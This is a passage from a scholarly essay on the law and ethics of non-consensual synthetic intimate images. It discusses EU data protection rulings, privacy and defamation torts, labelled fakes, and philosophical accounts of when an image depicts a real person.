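In December 2025 the Court ruled that Russmedia shared responsibility for the data in the advertisement. The operator of such a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before it publishes them, and check whether the advertiser is the person the data concern. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse publication unless the advertiser "can demonstrate" that this person explicitly consented or that another exception applies, according to the ruling reproduced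 in FRA's *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025). The Court also cited Russmedia's broad terms of service as evidence that it was publishing partly for its own purposes. Woods thinks the reasoning could extend to other platforms and to non-consensual intimate images, but it is unclear how far, and the ruling doesn't bind UK courts.

Regulators have since applied similar principles to image generators. In February 2026, 61 data protection authorities signed the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (EDPS, 2026), which expresses concern about realistic images of identifiable people made "without their knowledge and consent". According to IDPC's *International Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Statement on Privacy Risks* (2026), the signatories expect organizations that develop or use these systems to build in safeguards against non-consensual intimate images.

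The regulation may not apply to the individual maker at all, because its household exemption excludes anything a person does with data for purely personal or household purposes. According to Privacy Company's guide, this includes making a deepfake and sharing it within one's personal circle. The exemption doesn't extend to the company that provides the software. It also doesn't cover publication on a website, as the Court decided in 2003 in the case of a church volunteer who had posted details about members of her parish (Thomas Helbing, *CJEU, judgment of 6 November 2003, C-101/01, Lindqvist*).

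Social media accounts fall somewhere in between. In the Dutch grandmother's case, the judge accepted that the exemption might cover a personal Facebook page. TAGAlliances' *The Household Exemption in GDPR* explains that the judge didn't apply it because it wasn't clear how she had protected her accounts or whether search engines could find the photos.

Legislators included the exemption partly because they thought household activities were unlikely to do significant harm. Van de Sloot, in *Home is where the heart is*, questions whether this still holds now that ordinary citizens have much greater access to data processing. Even when the regulation applies, someone has to identify the maker. *Data protection evaluation of deepfake technology in the context of the GDPR* concludes that in most cases the law can't yet deal with the risks effectively because makers are hard to identify.

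A man who uses the graduate's photo at home to make a synthetic nude of her, and shows nobody, probably doesn't break European data protection law, because the regulation doesn't cover his private activities. This exemption doesn't depend on her permission, and whether he wrongs her is a separate question.

### Stall's "post-consent" proposal

In the law review article *From Consent to Control*, Stall thinks lawmakers should stop basing their rules on consent. Her main reason is that victims of deepfake pornography usually learn about the images after they are made, so they never get to agree or refuse. Permission given once also can't protect someone whose photos stay online for years. She proposes a "post-consent framework" in which people keep control over their digital identity "even after they have posted an image online."

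The framework has four principles. The first is a right to control how others represent a person's digital self, which Stall regards as an extension of the physical self. The second is that the law should recognize psychological harm without proof of lost money or reputation. The third shifts attention from the victim's consent to the accountability of makers and platforms. The fourth defines autonomy as continuing control, so a victim could act against each later use of an image as well as the first.

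Consent can matter even when a person has no opportunity to refuse, so Stall's main reason doesn't show that it is irrelevant. The sleeping train passenger whose hair a stranger cuts has no chance to refuse, and she can complain precisely that she didn't consent. Consent also needn't be a single, permanent grant, since on Dougherty's account it has limits from the start and the person who gives it can withdraw it.

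Stall's own proposal also depends on permission. She suggests that a platform should have to remove a reported image unless its maker can prove that he had permission. The victim would no longer have to show that she hadn't agreed, but her consent would still be the maker's defence. The Court of Justice put the burden of proof in much the same place in the Russmedia case, under a law that expressly requires consent. Stall also wants to make creating such images a crime, but this approach is harder to apply in criminal trials, where prosecutors normally have to prove every part of an offence.

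Her proposal therefore largely keeps consent but gives it a different role. Someone who controls the use of her image can allow some uses and refuse others, and allowing a use is consenting to it. Permission has a similar role in Kirkpatrick's view that people have authority over their own image.

People may also not be entitled to full control over their images. Nissenbaum, whom Bit by Bit quotes, denies that privacy is a right to control and describes it as "a right to appropriate flow of personal information." If the graduate had full control over her image, she could forbid the joke about her cap, and a politician could forbid an unflattering cartoon. Stall anticipates this objection and replies that her framework would apply only to deepfake pornography, which people rarely if ever use for satire. That makes the proposal much more reasonable, but it then relies on the sexual content,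 rather than a general right to control one's digital identity, to distinguish the nudified photo from the cartoon.

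## Whether a fake exposes a person or misrepresents them

When a woman says she never consented to a synthetic intimate image, she implies that she had a claim against it that only she could waive. This might be her claim to privacy, which a nude image of her seems to violate by exposing her. She may also have a claim not to be portrayed falsely, and the image is false because it shows something that never happened. But the two complaints are hard to reconcile, because exposing someone normally means showing something true about her.

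### What a nudified photo reveals

In *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them*, Koplin and Bhatia (2026) think it is a mistake to treat these images as a violation of privacy, though that is most people's first thought. Whatever method the maker uses, the software can't recover what is under the clothes in the source photo. The result looks convincing because most human bodies are alike in the ways that matter for a sexual picture. Sexual privacy, they argue, concerns information particular to a person. A man violates his former girlfriend's privacy by telling his friends about her sexual history, but not by telling them that she has a body and probably sometimes has sex.

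Koplin and Bhatia also have a practical reason for resisting the language of privacy. Nudification apps sell the fantasy of access to a woman's body without her consent. Anyone who says the apps reveal private information agrees with their advertising, and a victim who believes this has even more to be upset about.

Benn reaches the same conclusion by considering the source photo and the finished image separately. A public, non-sexual source photo discloses nothing private. The finished image is sexual and so looks like a violation of privacy, but Benn calls this violation "merely simulated" because nobody has intruded into the woman's actual affairs.

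Some synthetic images contain private information. A maker might start from a stolen nude, or add a scar he knows about because he used to live with the woman depicted. But if an invented body happened to match hers exactly, a stranger looking at it would have no way of knowing that, so he wouldn't learn anything about her body.

Benn doubts that privacy could settle the matter even where it is at stake. A woman who undresses in front of her partner loses some privacy, but he hasn't violated it, because she let him see her. On Benn's view, a complaint about privacy is therefore fundamentally a complaint about losing it without consent.

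None of this makes the images harmless. Koplin and Bhatia think people have a broader interest, distinct from privacy, in how others depict and see them, and that a vivid image can distort a viewer's idea of someone more than a fantasy would.

### Prosser's four torts

In American law, privacy covers more than secrets. In 1960 the legal scholar William Prosser sorted privacy cases into four torts, or civil wrongs for which a victim can sue. Kirkpatrick checks whether any of them explains what is wrong with a deepfake. He tests them on deliberately difficult cases, including an image that only its maker can ever see. Some of the answers change if the maker posts the image online.

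Intrusion upon seclusion is the tort of entering or spying on someone's private space or affairs, such as by hiding a camera in a guest's bedroom. A stranger who copies a graduation photo from an open account doesn't commit it, because the graduate published the photo herself. The tort doesn't cover what he does with the photo afterwards.

The tort of public disclosure of private facts requires someone to publicize a true fact about a person. If a stranger makes a fake nude from a graduate's photograph and keeps it to himself, he discloses nothing. If he posts it, he still reveals no fact about her body, because the body in the image is invented.

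False light, which means giving the public a false impression of someone, fits a posted image much better. It requires publicity, so it doesn't cover an image that stays on its maker's computer. It is also harder to apply if the maker labels the posted image "fake".

Appropriation means using someone's name or likeness for one's own advantage. The stranger has used the graduate's likeness, but Kirkpatrick doubts that the stranger gained the relevant kind of advantage, because many people who make these images only want to intimidate, harass or amuse themselves at someone's expense. That doubt seems a little hasty, since sexual pleasure and admiration from a forum are advantages of a sort. Still, a company that used her photo to sell toothpaste would commit the same tort, so appropriation doesn't explain why the nude image is worse than the advertisement.

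Victims' lawyers haven't always relied on false light, although in theory it is the tort that best fits a fake. *Pornographic Deep Fakes* (Keren-Paz, 2025) describes what seems to be the first American civil case about a synthetic intimate image, which began in New Jersey in 2024 after a classmate made and shared a fake of a 14-year-old. Besides various statutes, the claim relied on intrusion and public disclosure, but not false light.

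### Private facts and private subjects

Those lawyers were at least describing the case as many victims do. Koplin and Bhatia acknowledge that some victims feel that others have "seen them naked". A woman whose colleagues have looked at a convincing fake knows that they now have a picture of her naked in their minds, and that some of them may think it is accurate. If it isn't, she can hardly correct the details without discussing her real body. An understandable mistake about what the software can do could also explain the feeling.

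The legal scholar Danielle Citron takes this experience more seriously by defining privacy more broadly. She uses "sexual privacy" to mean people's control over the boundaries around their bodies and intimate lives, and she counts fake sex videos as one way of invading it. On this view, someone can invade a person's privacy without learning anything about them.

Keren-Paz defends a similar position with an analogy from genetics. If a person's gene is private, then so is every allele, or version, of it. Similarly, if the number of people someone has slept with is private, then it is an intrusion to announce that it is two, ten or thirty, whether or not that number is correct. Privacy is partly meant to keep other people from holding seemingly informed discussions of such things. A person's naked body is a private subject, so every realistic picture of it is private too, including the false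 ones.

Keren-Paz adds a procedural reason. If people had to sue in privacy over true statements and in defamation over false ones, every claimant would have to say whether the statement was true. He imagines a gay teenager from a religious community whom somebody is threatening to out. To get a remedy, the teenager would have to address whether he is gay, perhaps in front of his parents, when that is the question he wants to keep private.

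*Saving 'Souls'?* (Moosavian, 2026) explains that English judges have largely accepted this view. England's main privacy tort is misuse of private information. The claimant must first have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information, and the court then weighs her privacy against the other side's freedom of expression. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), a woman wanted to stop a former friend from publishing a book about their friendship. The friend argued that privacy law didn't apply to the parts that were untrue. The Court of Appeal replied that the question is "whether the information is private not whether it is true or false", and the Supreme Court took the same view in 2022.

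The closest case to a synthetic intimate image is probably *P v Quigley* (2008). A man threatened to publish a novella online that showed a thinly disguised couple in sexual activities he had made up. The couple got an injunction. The judge thought publication would intrude on a personal and intimate part of their lives, even though the activities were fictitious.

According to Moosavian, people who doubt that a deepfake can invade privacy rely on a distinction between revelation, which makes a hidden truth known, and depiction, which is fictional and so has no truth to reveal. Two of her other cases suggest that the distinction is less clear. In *Cooper v Turrell* (2011), a man published a claim that a chief executive had a brain tumour. The executive had a different health problem, and he felt compelled to tell his board and clients what it was. In a 2010 case, a celebrity feared that staying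 silent about a false story would lead people to speculate, and that denying it would draw even more attention. A false statement about a private subject can therefore cause a real loss of privacy by pushing someone to reveal the truth.

Falsity still matters when the court weighs the two sides, and it usually counts against the publisher. Moosavian thinks that since the tort covers false words, it must logically cover false pictures. But she knows of no deepfake case that has reached the courts under the tort, and the two cases about altered photographs, both from Northern Ireland, offer little guidance. In one, the judge found the photograph was genuine, and in the other, a newspaper had only cropped and enlarged a photograph.

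Some of this disagreement is about the word "privacy". Koplin, Bhatia and Benn mean a claim that others not learn certain things about a person or intrude on her real affairs. The English judges mean a claim that others leave certain subjects alone. The judges' sense is closer to what victims describe, and it is a good thing for a law to protect. However, two people who wonder whether a colleague is having an affair are also discussing a private subject. Hardly anyone would compare that to posting a realistic sex video of her, so the privacy of the subject doesn't explain the difference.

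### A claim against false portrayal

Perhaps the difference is that the video makes people think they have seen her do something she never did. De Ruiter (2021) gives the fullest account of this complaint in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, arguing that people have a right to digital self-representation. Under this right, others may not manipulate recordings of someone's face or voice to produce hyper-realistic footage that presents that person in ways they would object to. The right doesn't let people control every aspect of how others represent them online.

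De Ruiter begins with Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means, because they have wills of their own. This explains why it matters that the woman would have refused, but not what is special about using her face, since Kant identifies a person above all with her will. De Ruiter therefore adds the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that people don't have bodies but are bodies. She also borrows from the debate about face transplants, in which one surgeon remarked that "The human face is you". Other people recognize us and get to know us through our faces and voices, so someone who makes a woman's face appear to do things against her will interferes with how others come to know her.

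She supports this with a journalist's interviews with women who had found their faces in such videos. One of them, Kate, said that "you desperately want to say, 'That's not me!'" It would be strange to feel such an urgent need to disown a picture of someone else's knees. Another woman found it "weird and gross" to see her face where it shouldn't be.

The philosophers Story and Jenkins, whose argument Kirkpatrick discusses, focus on the distribution of fakes. They think people have a right not to have others tamper with their social identity, which is roughly who they are to the people around them. A teacher keeps her relationships with her husband, her headmaster and her pupils distinct partly by letting them know different things about her. Someone who sends all of them a fake sex video takes away some of her control over who she is to each of them.

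The right covers only intentional misrepresentations that matter socially, so a clip that puts Jim Carrey's face into a dull scene from *Spider-Man* doesn't violate it. Tampering also implies an intention to change how others see someone, so Story and Jenkins are much less sure that it is wrong to make a fake and keep it private.

The most useful idea here is phenomenal immediacy, meaning how hard a representation is to doubt. A parent who hears gossip that a teacher once appeared in pornography can wonder whether to believe it. If he watches a convincing fake video, he sees what looks like the teacher before he starts to wonder. A written lie with the same content would violate the same right, but the video is worse because it is harder to disbelieve.

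The effect may also outlast the correction. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people often keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was false. Story and Jenkins presume that this also applies to beliefs based on seeing something, but they found no study that had tested it.

Kirkpatrick has a counterexample to both accounts. A pornographic actor has made a scene and released it. Someone else hires a body double, re-enacts the scene frame by frame and puts the actor's face on the double. The result shows the actor doing something he did and was happy for the public to watch. Kirkpatrick thinks it still wrongs him, and his explanation is that people have authority over the use of their likeness. If he is right about the case, false portrayal can't fully explain the wrong, since the only false thing about the video is that it appears to be a recording. The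 case is less compelling than the graduate's, however, and some people will suspect that the actor's real grievance is about money.

Accuracy may matter even less as digital copies of people become interactive. In *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, Young (2026) proposes a claim against creating interactive copies of real people without their permission. Users can question, befriend or sexualize such a copy while the person is absent. Young points out that even an inaccurate copy may exploit her identity.

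### Why defamation fits badly

Some victims use defamation law, the existing remedy for damaging falsehoods. In 2024 the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, was seeking €100,000 in a defamation case against a father and son over a fake of her on an American pornography site. But defamation law protects reputation, which causes several difficulties.

Benn notes that a defamatory image has to show someone as morally depraved or ridiculous. She tests this on the clearest case, a fake sexual image of a child. Nobody should think less of the child because of the image, so it isn't defamatory, yet it plainly wrongs the child. Much the same is true of adults. Calling a fake nude of a woman defamatory implies that it would be discreditable for her to be naked or have sex. If everybody dropped that prejudice, the image would no longer be defamatory, but Benn doubts that the objection to it would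 disappear too.

Keren-Paz explains that English courts judge defamation by what "right-thinking" people would conclude. If such people don't hold a woman's sex life against her, she may lose her case even though her actual neighbours do.

De Ruiter objects that an explanation based on reputation doesn't cover every victim. She thinks a fake pornographic video would wrong the woman in it even if that woman were the only person who ever saw it, in which case nobody's opinion of her would have changed.

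A truthful caption can defeat a defamation claim. In *Charleston v NGN*, an English case from 1995, a newspaper published pictures from a pornographic computer game whose makers had put the faces of two television actors on other people's bodies. The article said the pictures were fake and criticized the game's makers. The actors argued that some readers would look at the pictures without reading the text, but they lost because the court considered the page as a whole. George, who favours defamation claims for deepfakes, however, argues from a 1936 American case that a realistic image can be defamatory even when its viewers know it is synthetic.

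### Fakes with a label on them

A label is a good test of the other accounts too. Suppose the stranger posts his fake nude of the graduate with "AI-generated" written across the top, and everyone who sees it reads and believes the label. If she complains that he has deceived people about her, he seems to have answered the complaint.

In practice, labels work less well than this. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) mentions a video that a Belgian party published in 2018, in which Donald Trump appeared to tell Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. Although the lips didn't match the words and the fake Trump said at the end that the video was fake, some commenters on the party's page apparently still thought it was real. People can also crop out a label or share the picture without its caption.

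Even if the label works, De Ruiter would still say that the stranger has wronged the graduate. For her, an acceptable deepfake has to meet three conditions: the person in it agrees or at least probably wouldn't mind, the maker announces that it is fake, and the maker has no malicious purpose. The label meets only the second. Her verdict is probably right, but it shows that her theory isn't mainly about false beliefs. Even when nobody is deceived, the stranger has used the graduate's face in a way she would refuse.

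Story and Jenkins can say that labelling the picture as fake doesn't cancel its immediacy, so the graduate's classmates will find it hard to look at her exactly as they did before. That is plausible, but it makes the strength of her complaint depend on her classmates' psychology. If they were very good at disregarding labelled pictures, she would have little to complain about.

Keren-Paz thinks images labelled as fake, which he calls "known fakes", should lead to liability in privacy as well, because their subject is private despite the label. He isn't certain of this, because a picture labelled as fake is close to an opinion, and the law protects opinions more than it protects false statements of fact.

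Keren-Paz has evidence that fakes can do damage even when people know they are fake. In one psychologist's experiment, readers judged a woman about as harshly after reading that she did *not* slap her little brother as after reading that she did. In a more recent study, people judged a person more harshly after satire than after direct criticism. Neither experiment used sexual images, so they show only that people can still associate someone with a claim they have rejected. Keren-Paz also cites a survey in which people blamed those responsible for deepfakes even when the deepfakes were labelled, although this measures public condemnation rather than harm to victims.

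The journalist Rana Ayyub could tell that the body in a fake video of her wasn't hers, and she still ended up in hospital with heart palpitations and anxiety. Some of her harassers may have believed the video, so her case doesn't show how a fake affects someone when nobody believes it. But her own distress didn't depend on any doubt about whether it was real. The lawyer Melville Nimmer wrote in 1968 that if someone put a young woman's face on another person's nude body and published the picture, her humiliation "would have nothing to do with truth or falsity."

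Rini and Cohen identify a harm that a fake can cause even if every viewer knows it is fake. They cite a political legend, which they think is almost certainly untrue, that Lyndon Johnson wanted to spread a rumour that his opponent had sex with pigs. His campaign manager objected that nobody would believe it, and Johnson answered that he only wanted to make the man deny it. A fake video can force a denial far more effectively. Its target may have to talk publicly about her sex life, and even if everyone accepts her denial, she has had to say something she had every right not to say. Rini and Cohen call this illocutionary harm, meaning harm to someone as a speaker. The chief executive who had to correct the story about his brain tumour was in a similar position.

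### When everyone expects a fake

If fakes become common enough, every picture will in effect be labelled as possibly fake. Viola and Voto (2023), in *Designed to abuse?*, think this may be good news. Photographs and films have a special hold on us, both as evidence and emotionally, and Viola and Voto expect this hold to break down as deepfakes spread. Intimate images would then lose much of their allure for people who circulate them without consent, and fewer would probably circulate. The paper's "qualified optimism" covers real recordings as well as synthetic ones.

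Because convincing fakes exist, a woman whose former partner leaks a real film of her can now say that it is fake, and people may believe her. De Ruiter and others worry about this excuse because a man filmed committing a crime can use it too, but it could be a real help to the victim of a leak.

One could also draw the bolder conclusion that the right response to a fake nude is indifference. On this view, the picture shows nothing true about the person in it, and soon nobody will think it does. It hurts because people are still embarrassed about nudity and still half believe what they see. If people stopped reacting, makers would lose their power over those they depict, whereas every new law and anguished article makes the pictures seem important.

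This is partly right as advice to an audience. The graduate's classmates and future employers should think no less of her because of a stranger's picture, and she would be spared a good deal if none of them did. It is much worse as advice to the graduate. She can't decide how other people react, and Ayyub's experience suggests that knowing a video is fake is not enough to make its subject indifferent to it. Even if she were indifferent, that wouldn't show that the stranger had done nothing wrong. Someone who doesn't much mind that a neighbour used her garden without asking can still say that he should have asked.

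The forecast about makers also looks doubtful now. If the appeal of these images depended on their passing for evidence, people who knew they were fake should have had little interest in them. But Rini and Cohen describe how the first users of Reddit's deepfakes forum commissioned custom videos, naming the actress and the act they wanted, so they knew the videos were fake. During the Grok episode, the requests were as public as the pictures, so anyone who followed a thread could see where the pictures came from. Photographs in general still had much of their old authority at the time, so Viola and Voto could reply that the real test is yet to come, but these users weren't looking for evidence.

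Rini and Cohen think the users who made these images wanted power. They use the term "virtual domination" for treating a particular woman as a toy that does whatever its owner says. This may not be true of every maker, and some are probably just curious or showing off to friends. But these users asked for pictures of real women even though software can produce endless sexual images of people who don't exist.

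## What makes an image an image of someone

The same software can produce equally lifelike sexual pictures of a woman who doesn't exist and of a real woman. Only the real woman can object that she didn't consent, because only the second picture is of somebody. It is hard to say what makes it a picture of her, since no camera recorded the scene and the software invented the body. Benn gives the fullest answer, and her argument that people have a claim against such images of themselves depends on it.

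### Benn's four premises

Benn writes about "pornography", and her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An image can be of a person in two ways. It can look like her, or it can have a material connection to her, as a photograph has to whatever was in front of the camera.
2. Both connections can survive when someone alters the photograph.
3. Adding sexual content to an ordinary photo of someone can turn it into pornography.
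4. Making pornography of a person requires that person's consent.

She concludes that making a sexual image from a woman's photo without her consent wrongs her, whatever happens to the image afterwards.

Likeness is the more obvious connection, but it raises the question of who has to recognize the person. American federal law on sexual images of children, which Benn discusses, asks whether a child is recognizable by face, likeness or other distinguishing feature, such as a unique birthmark. Benn finds this test narrow, because few birthmarks are that unusual, and subjective, because sometimes only people who know the child well would recognize her.

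The material connection is a physical trace, like a footprint. Light from the graduate reached the camera and left a record there. Benn quotes the critic Susan Sontag, who thought most people would choose a faded, barely legible photograph of Shakespeare over another glorious portrait by Holbein. Sontag wrote that having the photograph would be "like having a nail from the True Cross."

Either connection can exist without the other. A photograph of a woman from the neck down, or one so bad that she is only a blur, is still a photograph of her, though she might not recognize herself in it. If the picture is sexual, she can object to it even though nobody could ever link it to her. This is Benn's best evidence that the material connection matters in itself.

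Benn borrows an example of likeness without a connection from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawls across some sand, and by chance its path looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. In *Brains in a vat*, Putnam says most people would deny that the ant has made a picture of Churchill, because it has never seen him and didn't mean to draw him. Benn infers that likeness may not be enough to require anyone's consent unless something else ties the image to the person. In a deepfake, the source photo does this.

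### What alteration preserves

Benn defends her second premise with history. By the 1850s photographers were combining several negatives into one print, partly because an exposure long enough for the main subject overexposed the sky. Victorian studios routinely removed wrinkles and slimmed waists. A phone can now apply a filter before it takes the picture, so no unaltered original exists. Someone who adds a filter to a nude photograph still needs the consent of the person in it. Benn concludes that no line between photographs and altered images is sharp enough to justify requiring consent for one and not the other.

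Two things can differ without a sharp line between them, as day and night do. *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes* describes deepfakes as an in-between case, because they aren't photographic but manipulate camera recordings to mimic photographs. Still, Benn's argument requires only that some alterations leave the connection in place, and nudifying a photo while keeping the graduate's face seems to be one of them.

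However, the connection may cover less of the picture than Benn needs. Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, imagines cutting a funny hat out of one photograph and pasting it onto a photograph of Abraham Lincoln. He discusses the philosopher Kendall Walton's view that we literally see things through photographs of them. On that view, someone looking at the collage sees Lincoln and sees a hat, but doesn't see Lincoln wearing the hat. In the same way, someone looking at the stranger's fake sees the graduate's face but doesn't see her naked, because only the face comes from a photograph of her.

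So the material connection can't by itself make the fake a sexual picture of her. If the stranger had kept only her left hand and given it to an invented woman, the hand would still be a trace of the graduate, but hardly anyone would call the result a nude of her. The actual fake is a nude of her because the whole picture represents her as naked, and it represents her because people can recognize her and the stranger meant it to be her. Likeness matters more here than Benn's discussion of photographs suggests.

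### When a photo becomes pornography

Benn's third premise relies on a definition by the philosopher Michael Rea. Rea's *What Is Pornography?* (2001) starts with a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe. People considered it pornographic when it appeared in a calendar in the late 1940s, and two states banned it. *Life* magazine printed it in 1996, and this apparently did not make *Life* a pornographic magazine. If *Hustler* had printed it, most people would have called it pornography again.

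Rea therefore defines pornography by its expected use. Something is pornography if it is reasonable to believe that most of its intended audience will treat it as pornography. A person treats a picture that way, roughly, if he wants its content to arouse him, would have little interest in it otherwise, and isn't looking at it as part of an intimate or friendly exchange with the person it shows. The definition applies to individual copies, so the copy in the calendar can be pornography when the copy in *Life* isn't. It also allows for pornography without nudity, such as magazines full of shoes on an island of shoe fetishists that Rea imagines.

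This helps Benn explain how a stranger can make pornography out of a graduation photo. The stranger adds content that changes how viewers will probably use the photo. Benn thinks the stranger could also make pornography by changing only the setting, for example by putting an ordinary beach photo on a hardcore website, and would need the pictured person's consent for that too.

But the definition leaves out people Benn presumably wants to protect. Rea considers a man who charges his neighbours to look at explicit photos of his wife that he had made only for himself. Rea says these photos aren't pornography, because the neighbours weren't their intended audience. The wife still has an obvious complaint. If a classmate makes a fake nude of the graduate so that others will laugh at her, he may not expect it to arouse many of them. And if a man makes one of his girlfriend as a surprise for them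 both to enjoy, it might fall under the exception for intimacy, though she may well think he should have asked.

Rea's definition isn't at fault here, because he wanted to capture how people use the word "pornography" rather than list the pictures that require consent. Benn could avoid the difficulty by replacing "pornography" with "sexual images" in her premises. She would then need another explanation of the beach photo, but the graduate's case would be unaffected, because the fake is explicit whoever looks at it.

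### From the hidden camera to the fake

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Benn derives it from cases of real recordings, such as a host's secret film of his guests. She then extends the requirement to fakes, arguing that whatever explains the objection to an identifiable person appearing in a sexual photograph should also explain the objection to a fake.

A critic can deny that the two objections need the same explanation. Perhaps the host needed the couple's permission because the hidden camera recorded what they really did. Fakes might be wrong for some other reason, or might not be wrong until somebody shares them. Benn's examples of headless and blurry photographs don't rebut this objection, because those photographs also record a real body. She shows convincingly that a fake can be an image of someone. Many people will agree that a sexual image of someone requires her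 consent even when it records nothing about her, but Benn assumes this more than she proves it.

The premise also doesn't establish how bad each violation is. The Prindle Institute's *The Wrong of Explicit Simulated Depictions* compares a realistic fake with a painting of someone nude. Both may depict the person without her consent, and both can become public, but the fake seems worse, which the article suggests is because viewers find it more believable. Benn can accept that, since she claims only to have found one thing wrong with fakes. But if the painter used the woman's likeness to make pornography, Benn's conclusion applies to him as well, and people who think painters should be free to do this will want to know where her argument fails.

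### Handprints and pixels

The idea that using a physical trace of someone can require their consent leads to awkward cases. A photographer causes a photograph just as much as the person in front of the camera, yet nobody thinks it is a photograph of the photographer. Benn also imagines a couple having sex in the alley behind her house, one of whom leaves a handprint in the wet paint on her fence. If she later uses the handprint in a pornographic image, does she need that person's consent?

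Benn calls these issues "thorny" and doesn't expect everyone to agree. She thinks that where there is a material connection, a person's claim gets stronger the more the image resembles them. She adds that people might understandably object to some uses of traces that don't resemble them. Someone would be horrified if a racist terrorist organization adopted her handprint as its symbol, or if her photographs of tidy playrooms became backgrounds in abuse images. Such horror is understandable, but people can also be horrified by uses of things they have no right to control. Benn sets the question aside.

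Benn also briefly considers a case where a maker takes one pixel from a photo of someone and bases the skin colour of an otherwise invented figure on it. She thinks this link is "perhaps not strong enough", and leaves the question of exactly where to draw the line to future research.

Magnus's discussion of Lincoln suggests a helpful test for any of Benn's cases, asking whether the image would look different if the person had looked different. Magnus asked an image generator for Lincoln in a funny hat, and the result looked like Lincoln. He points out that if Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the nose in the generated picture would probably look different too, because the software learned from photographs of Lincoln.

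This test excludes the photographer, because his own appearance makes no difference to the picture, but includes the woman photographed from the neck down. The handprint depends only on the shape of one hand, and the pixel only on one patch of skin, which is why any claim based on them seems so weak. The test sets no minimum for how much dependence is enough. A law needs a cutoff, but a moral claim can weaken as the dependence decreases, and Benn's sliding scale allows for that.

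### A picture made from a name

In defining deepfake pornography, Benn assumes that the maker starts from photographs of real people. She says in a note that completely synthetic images of a real person are rare and becoming rarer. That claim already looks dated. According to the Prindle Institute, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread in January 2024 from an online forum where users had made a game of generating such pictures of famous women, and one post reached 47 million views before it was deleted.

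She is also undecided about whether such images require consent. In the note, she leaves open whether a maker's intention to depict someone can replace the missing photograph. Yet she concludes that her argument can explain what is objectionable about a wholly synthetic image whose maker means the person to be identifiable. It can do so only if that intention is enough or there is some other connection to the person.

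Suppose a man types an actress's name and a sexual request into an image generator, without uploading a photo, and the result looks like her. It also passes Magnus's test, because the generator learned her face from photographs. The picture doesn't have to be a photograph to be a picture of her, though Magnus doesn't think it is equivalent to one. A generator can go wrong in ways that a camera can't, such as when a name is misspelled. When he asked for "Ehbruham Lynkon", he got a man who didn't look much like Lincoln.

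Magnus had earlier considered a different answer in *Can AI let me see Karl Marx* (2022), on which a photograph is *of* Marx, a painted portrait is *about* Marx, and a generated image merely resembles him, because the software doesn't intend to depict anyone. This overlooks the man using the software, who, unlike Putnam's ant, intends to depict a particular person. His picture is therefore about the actress at least as much as a painter's would be.

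Philosophers disagree about what determines whom a picture depicts. In *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness*, Newall (2011) explains that Richard Wollheim and Robert Hopkins think it is the maker's intention, while Dominic Lopes thinks it is the source of the information in the picture. Newall thinks that photographs and other pictures have different standards. The disagreement hardly matters in the actress's case, because the man intended to depict her and the information about her face came from her.

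Masotti (2026) argues in *Depiction and synthetic images* that AI-generated images are strong counterexamples to the view that an image depicts something only if its maker intended it to, but he finds none of the alternatives satisfactory. One alternative is that synthetic images don't depict anything, which he says has counterintuitive implications for our ethical practices. In the actress's case, it would mean that the picture her colleagues are passing around isn't a picture of her.

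If the man types in the graduate's name instead, the generator has probably never learned her face, so it produces an image of some other young woman. He intended to depict the graduate, but intention can only direct an existing likeness at someone, and this picture neither looks like her nor depends on how she looks. He can still post it with her name underneath and mislead people who have never met her. That would wrong her in much the same way as a written lie.

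### Accidental lookalikes

Suppose a man wants a picture of an invented woman and gets one that looks exactly like a nurse he has never heard of. If an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Churchill hasn't drawn Churchill, this man hasn't made a picture of the nurse. He also couldn't have asked for her consent, since he didn't know she existed.

Benn's closest example is a pair of identical twins, one of whom appears in pornography. The other may object because people will think it is her. The performer can answer that only she was filmed. Benn can see both sides, but the performer seems to have the stronger case. If the film required her sister's consent, her sister could veto what the performer did with her own body. The sister has good reason to want people told the truth, but that doesn't give her a right to stop the film.

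The nurse's situation changes once somebody notices the resemblance. If a colleague finds the picture and sends it around the hospital as a picture of her, he uses her likeness on purpose and wrongs her, even though he didn't make the picture. The original maker would also be using her likeness on purpose if he learned about her and then generated more pictures because they looked like her.

A woman who resembles the person in a synthetic image may never find out whether the resemblance was an accident, because the software may have been trained on photographs of her. Lawmakers who want to protect her also have to decide how close the resemblance must be for the image to count as one of her, whatever caused the resemblance.

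### Many faces and millions of photos

A maker can also blend photographs of twenty women so evenly that nobody recognizes any of them. Unlike in a collage, no part of the result comes from just one person. Each woman has affected the result a little, so each might have a weak claim on Benn's scale. Each could reasonably object to the use of her photograph, but it is hard to argue that the maker has created a sexual picture of her in particular. The twenty weak claims also don't add up to one strong claim, because none of the women can complain on behalf of the others. If one woman's face dominates the blend and her friends recognize her, she is in much the same position as the graduate.

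The blend is much larger when a model learns from millions of photographs. Benn points out in another note that if altering a photo never breaks the link between a person and the resulting image, anyone whose photos helped train a model might object whenever someone uses it to generate pornography. A picture of an entirely invented woman would then require the consent of millions of people, and any one of them could forbid it.

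Benn doesn't endorse this conclusion, and Magnus's test gives a reason to resist it. If one of those millions had had a different nose, the invented woman would almost certainly look the same, whereas if the actress had had a different nose, it would show in the images of her. A model can therefore learn from both women's photographs but produce images of only one of them.

People whose photographs were used to train an image model may have a complaint against the company that built it, even if no generated image looks like them. Someone who posted her wedding photos might strongly object to a company using them to develop a product that makes pornography. Her complaint would be about what the company did with her photographs, so she could make it before anyone had generated an image.

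### The performer's body

A face-swap uses a particular performer's body as well as someone else's face, so more than one person may have a claim. Story and Jenkins discuss a case in which a woman, Franny, puts Daniel's face onto footage of another man, Manny, having sex. They ask whether Manny also has a claim against her.

Story and Jenkins think that if the video depicts Manny at all, it does so much less than it depicts Daniel, because people's social identities depend more on their faces and voices than on the rest of their bodies. The video also doesn't misrepresent what Manny did, since anyone who recognized his body and concluded that he had performed those acts would be right. They see the use of his body as a kind of exploitation, in which Franny profits from his work without paying him properly. They add that the same could be true of the film's writer, director of photography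 and the rest of the crew.

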